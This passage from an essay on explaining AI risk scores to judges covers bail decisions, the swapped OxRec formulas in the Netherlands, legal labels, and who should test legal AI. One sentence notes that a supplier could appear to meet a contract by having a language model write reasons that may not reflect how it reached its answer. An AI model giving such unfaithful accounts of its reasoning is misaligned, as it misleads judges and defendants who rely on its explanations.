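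Quebec's guidelines include an optional checklist with questions on whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The software could enforce this by showing the score only after the judge has saved a note of her analysis. But she may then defend her first view, as the judges whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed may have done. Listing open questions in the note, as well as a likely result, should help. It would be best to leave out the language model's draft reasons, or at least for the judge not to open them until she has written her own.

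The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may offer a comparison for the fourth step, since it reportedly has the parties confirm its summary of their claims. With a similar check, a defendant or his lawyer could catch a missing hospital visit by reading the summary carefully, but they could not tell whether the system then gave the visit any weight. Parties to an arbitration have also agreed to the process, unlike a defendant facing jail.

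The fifth step requires reasons that stand without the score, which makes it unclear why the judge needs a score at all. It can still help by sending her back to the file, for instance to a missed hearing that she had overlooked. But in a close case the score might be the deciding factor. She can then disregard it and lose whatever accuracy it adds, or rely on it and say so, which treats it as evidence that the defendant can contest. The worst choice would be to rely on it and leave it out of the judgment. Wisconsin's rule in *Loomis*, which requires independent reasons, cannot prevent this, but the stored note might expose it. If she leaned towards release in the note but ordered detention in the judgment, and nothing new came up except the score, the appeal judges have good grounds to ask what changed her mind.

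Judges may object that such a note belongs to their confidential deliberations. The court could seal it and let only the appeal judges open it, or record just the provisional result and the time.

All this takes longer than reading a score off a screen. To save time, the court could skip the software whenever the judge is inclined to release the defendant and the prosecutor does not object. The court would lose any warning the score might have given about those defendants. But if 25 of the 40 cases in the three-hour session ended this way after three minutes each, the judge would have seven minutes for each of the other 15.

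## What expertise does building a legal explainer take?

The procedure for the bail case assumes that the software computes the right score and explains it correctly, but no single profession can guarantee both. The Dutch probation service uses OxRec, a reoffending score also used in Sweden, when it advises prosecutors and judges. The Dutch justice inspectorate's press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) reports that the software contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. Security Management, under the same title, reports that the formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped since 2018. The software mostly underestimated the risk, especially for drug users and people with serious mental illnesses.

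According to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), about 21 per cent of risk categories were wrong for general reoffending and 6 per cent for violent reoffending. The service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year, so the error rate for general reoffending amounts to roughly 9,000 assessments a year.

A faithful explainer would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have correctly reported how the faulty software weighed each fact. Somebody had to check whether the software computed the score its developers intended, which is a job for a statistician or a careful tester.

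### Which grounds may count?

Lawyers and judges have to decide which facts a system may use and which of those a party must be able to contest. OxRec, for example, uses a neighbourhood score and income. According to a second set of answers from the Tweede Kamer (2026), such factors are correlated with reoffending, but the inspectorate thinks these two may lead to indirect discrimination. Dutch law allows distinctions based on such factors under strict conditions, and more data about reoffending will not show whether OxRec meets them.

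Without lawyers, engineers can also build an explainer for a task that no court performs. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, argues that most "explainable" legal prediction lacks legal substance. Several of the models in the article rely on facts that are available only after the court has decided. The bail software would have the same flaw if it had learned from files that mention which jail the defendant went to. Its explanations could be perfectly faithful and still be useless to a judge who has not decided yet.

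Medvedeva also criticises researchers who grade generated reasoning by how many words it shares with a real judgment. "A curfew would be enough to bring him to court" and "A curfew would not be enough to bring him to court" differ by one word, so the wrong one would still score highly.

Legal experts could grade the reasoning instead, but Medvedeva calls this costly, subjective and impractical at scale. That is probably true for thousands of cases. The study by Raina and colleagues needed only three law students, however, so a court could afford a similar small test before buying a system.

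### Who decides what a label means?

Engineers often treat a legal label as ground truth, the correct answer they grade the model against. This fails when trained people disagree about the label, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did on about a fifth of their contract examples. If two lawyers disagree that often and a model matches one of them 95 per cent of the time, the model has probably learned that lawyer's habits as well as the law.

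Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, divide the work into collecting legal data, annotating it and verifying the output. For difficult labels, they want several experts to annotate each example and then reconcile their differences. They add that persistent disagreement may show that the legal concept is unclear. In that case, the explainer should probably show the judge that experts disagree, because a majority vote would hide a question she has to decide.

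Expert labels are expensive, but they can greatly improve a model's performance. Koenecke and colleagues describe work in which GPT-4 and Llama-2 struggled to identify modes of legal reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions, even with instructions like those given to human annotators. A much smaller model, trained on legal text and then on expert labels, came close to human performance. Newer models may need fewer labeled examples, but a court would still need expert labels to check whether they do.

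The team should also include court clerks, because they know how the records were produced. Software that converts trial transcripts into usable text can split a prosecutor's statement and attribute part of it to another speaker. In the bail case, the prosecutor's claim that the defendant "had no excuse" might then appear in the file as the defendant's admission.

### What can anyone know about the model?

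Machine-learning and interpretability researchers have to tell the court which explanations are possible. Otherwise, the court may write a contract that requires a language model to "state its true reasons". The supplier can appear to comply by having the model write a paragraph of reasons, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. A researcher would replace the clause with a testable requirement, such as the supplier rerunning any case with one fact changed.

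LEXplain, a research project on explanation in legal practice, brings together lawyers and computer scientists. It runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the Research Council of Norway, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)*. It studies decisions by public authorities, not courts, and works with tax and social authorities in Norway and Denmark. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain explained* describes a plan to combine language models with knowledge and structure from legislation and legal practice. The researchers hope these hybrid systems can support the reasons officials must give for individual decisions.

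The project's published results are mostly conceptual so far. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain kick-off in Paris* reports that the team presented a draft paper on legal justification and explainable AI to outside scholars. Legal theorist Pierre Brunet challenged the paper's use of the term "justificatory explanations", and law professor Mathilde Cohen started a debate about what "high quality" means. The scholars liked the idea that a more complex case should require a better justification. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain Explained* describes a later conference where speakers were still discussing what counts as a good enough reason and how to identify "similar" cases.

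This work is slow, but the arguments are useful. An engineer who asks the lawyers for a specification will find that they have not yet agreed on one, and it is better to learn this in a workshop than after the software is in use.

### What will readers and opponents do?

Psychologists and interface designers test what people understand from an explanation and how they act on it. Without these tests, a team can release a correct explanation that judges misread. For example, Yacoby and colleagues interviewed judges who mistook hypothetical changes to a defendant's record for facts.

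Training may matter as much as the wording of an explanation. Koenecke and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Virginia of Praxis, a grid that converts a risk score and the type of charge into a recommended level of supervision. Pretrial officers who had trained on Praxis were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release than those who had not. Judges released defendants in the Praxis group 1.9 times more often at their first appearance, and those defendants were less likely to miss a hearing or be rearrested. The trial tested the grid and its training together and did not compare explanations, but it suggests that a court should budget for training as well as software.

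Security testers look for ways to manipulate the system by trying to write filings that break it. A statistician instead samples typical filings, and may correctly report that the system handles 98 per cent of them well. If the team has only a statistician, that figure may lead a court to trust the system even when a party has studied its weaknesses.

### What does the defendant need?

Litigants and their advocates know what they need in order to respond. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to a decision need a justification as well as a description of how the system works. For the bail defendant, the justification would be the court's reason for treating a missed hearing as a ground for detention, and he can argue with that reason.

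Mansi and colleagues distinguish legally informative material, which tells people about their rights, from legally actionable material, which is not about law but can be used in a legal dispute, as a patient might use a doctor's notes. A notice that the defendant may ask the court to correct its records is legally informative, while a dated copy of the entry marking him as having missed the hearing is legally actionable. Designers without a defence lawyer on the team could easily provide the notice and forget the copy.

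Mansi and colleagues recommend that developers and lawyers read lawsuits about AI together to find out what people need. They also suggest studying databases of reported incidents, because lawsuits take years and miss some failures. For example, the health software company Epic withdrew a sepsis prediction tool because it disrupted patient care, without anyone having to sue. Their paper sets out a position and does not test whether explanations designed this way work better, but the advice is easy to follow. A public defender's office could start with its own files and count how often a wrong court record, rather than a wrong weight, decided a case.

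### Where meaning gets lost

Each group hands its work to the next in a different language. For the bail software, the handovers might go like this:

1. **Legal requirement.** The lawyers write: "The defendant must be able to contest any fact that was decisive for the suggestion."
2. **Measurable test.** The engineers and statisticians write: "For each of 500 past defendants, the explainer must list every recorded fact whose removal would bring the score down to 40 or below."
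3. **Wording on the screen.** The designers write: "Without the missed hearing, the software would not have suggested detention."

The test fails when either of two facts is enough on its own, though it looks like a fair translation of the requirement. Suppose another defendant has a missed hearing and a pending charge, and would score 50 with either one and 65 with both. Removing either fact leaves him at 50, still above 40, so the explainer passes the test without listing anything he could contest. Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two people independently start fires, either of which would have burned down the house. An engineer who has never heard of those cases may not think of it. The team could fix the test by also removing facts in pairs.

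The explainer relies on recorded facts, which may differ from the facts the lawyers had in mind. The lawyers meant "missed hearing" to cover a defendant who stayed away from court without a good excuse, but the clerks may use the same code for every absence, including a stay in hospital. The explainer will then accurately report what was recorded, and the judge will assume that the entry has the same meaning as in the statute.

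The designers wanted a short sentence, so they left out the new score of 38. A judge could take the sentence to mean "without the missed hearing, he would be safe to release", although 38 is barely below the threshold. Including the two numbers would help but make the sentence longer.

To catch such losses, the lawyer who wrote the requirement should see the final screen. The team could also ask a few judges to explain the sentence in their own words, then compare their answers with the requirement. Mansi and colleagues note that researchers and lawyers do not agree on what counts as an "explanation", so two people can approve the same document but expect different software.

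### Which checks need outsiders?

The team building the explainer can run checks that the court can easily repeat. Outsiders should run those that depend on judgement or that the team wants the explainer to pass.

| Check | Can the building team do it? | A cheap version for a small court |
|---|---|---|
| The score follows the agreed formula | Yes | A clerk recalculates 20 scores |
| The explanation matches the model | Yes, if someone else repeats it | Change one fact in each of 20 files and compare the new score with the explanation |
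| The labels mean what the law means | Only with outside lawyers | Two lawyers label 50 entries separately |
| Readers understand the explanation | Only early trials | Five judges and five defence lawyers put it in their own words |
| The score predicts well for this court's defendants | No | Share a study with other courts |
| The system resists manipulation | No | Share a security tester with other courts |

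The first check in the table would probably have caught the Dutch mistake. If a share *e* of the results is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* randomly chosen cases is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With 21 per cent of risk categories wrong, a clerk who recalculated 20 results would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding an error. If each recalculation took 15 minutes, the check would have taken five hours. Rare errors require a larger sample. If one result in 100 is wrong, recalculating 20 gives only an 18 per cent chance of finding an error, and the court would need to recalculate about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. The clerk also needs the correct formula, which is another reason for a court to refuse a secret one.

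The mistake lasted more than seven years, until an outside body investigated. According to the foreword to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the inspectorate had only just begun to supervise algorithms. The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid planned to bring it back after repairs because it considered the tool good for efficiency and consistency.

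European law does not require an outside check of this kind before a judicial tool goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, suppliers of AI systems for the justice sector assess their own compliance with the AI Act. The amendments of July 2026 did not change that rule, although the Commission can require outside assessment later. Some tools may fall outside the Act entirely. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec to discuss where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

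A court can ask the supplier its own questions. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) offers a 35-item questionnaire for organisations that build or use legal AI. It covers bias, cost, explainability and what the organisation does to prevent over-reliance. It also includes a question about whether a legal expert oversaw the system during testing, though this is listed under time and cost.

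The questionnaire would be a reasonable way to start a purchase, but the article reports no trial of it. It asks which explanation methods the supplier chose and why, but not whether anyone tested the explanations against the model. A supplier could answer most of the questions with reassuring prose, so a court should also ask for the test results.

Gültekin-Várkonyi based the questionnaire on the AI Act's duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Lawmakers have since weakened that duty. Under the new text from the Council of the EU (2026), suppliers and users must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a specific level.

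Koenecke and colleagues consider verifying the output the hardest and most important of their three tasks. They reason that users will usually notice missing data and can discount labels they know to be wrong, but a fluent wrong answer looks like a right one. This somewhat underestimates the risk from bad labels. If engineers train and test a model on the same mistaken labels, the test results will look fine and nobody will know to discount the labels. But Koenecke and colleagues are probably right that a court with little money should put verification first.

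Few courts can pay for all of this expertise. Koenecke and colleagues point out that many courts lack robust IT budgets, and some still distribute poor scans of printed documents. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) summarises a paper by Neel Guha and others, who argue that the field has paid too little attention to who tests legal AI and what incentives they have. They suggest that an independent public body do the testing if there is money for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests facial recognition, is one candidate. If money is scarce, they would focus on areas where extra information helps most, such as bankruptcy or child custody, where people are likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

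Many courts use the same risk-scoring tool, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of evaluating it. Suppose an outside evaluation costs 200,000 euros. One small court could not justify that, but 40 courts could pay 5,000 each and publish the result for every defence lawyer to use. Each court would still have to check its own records and threshold, since an evaluator elsewhere would not know, for example, that the local clerks record a hospital stay as a missed hearing.
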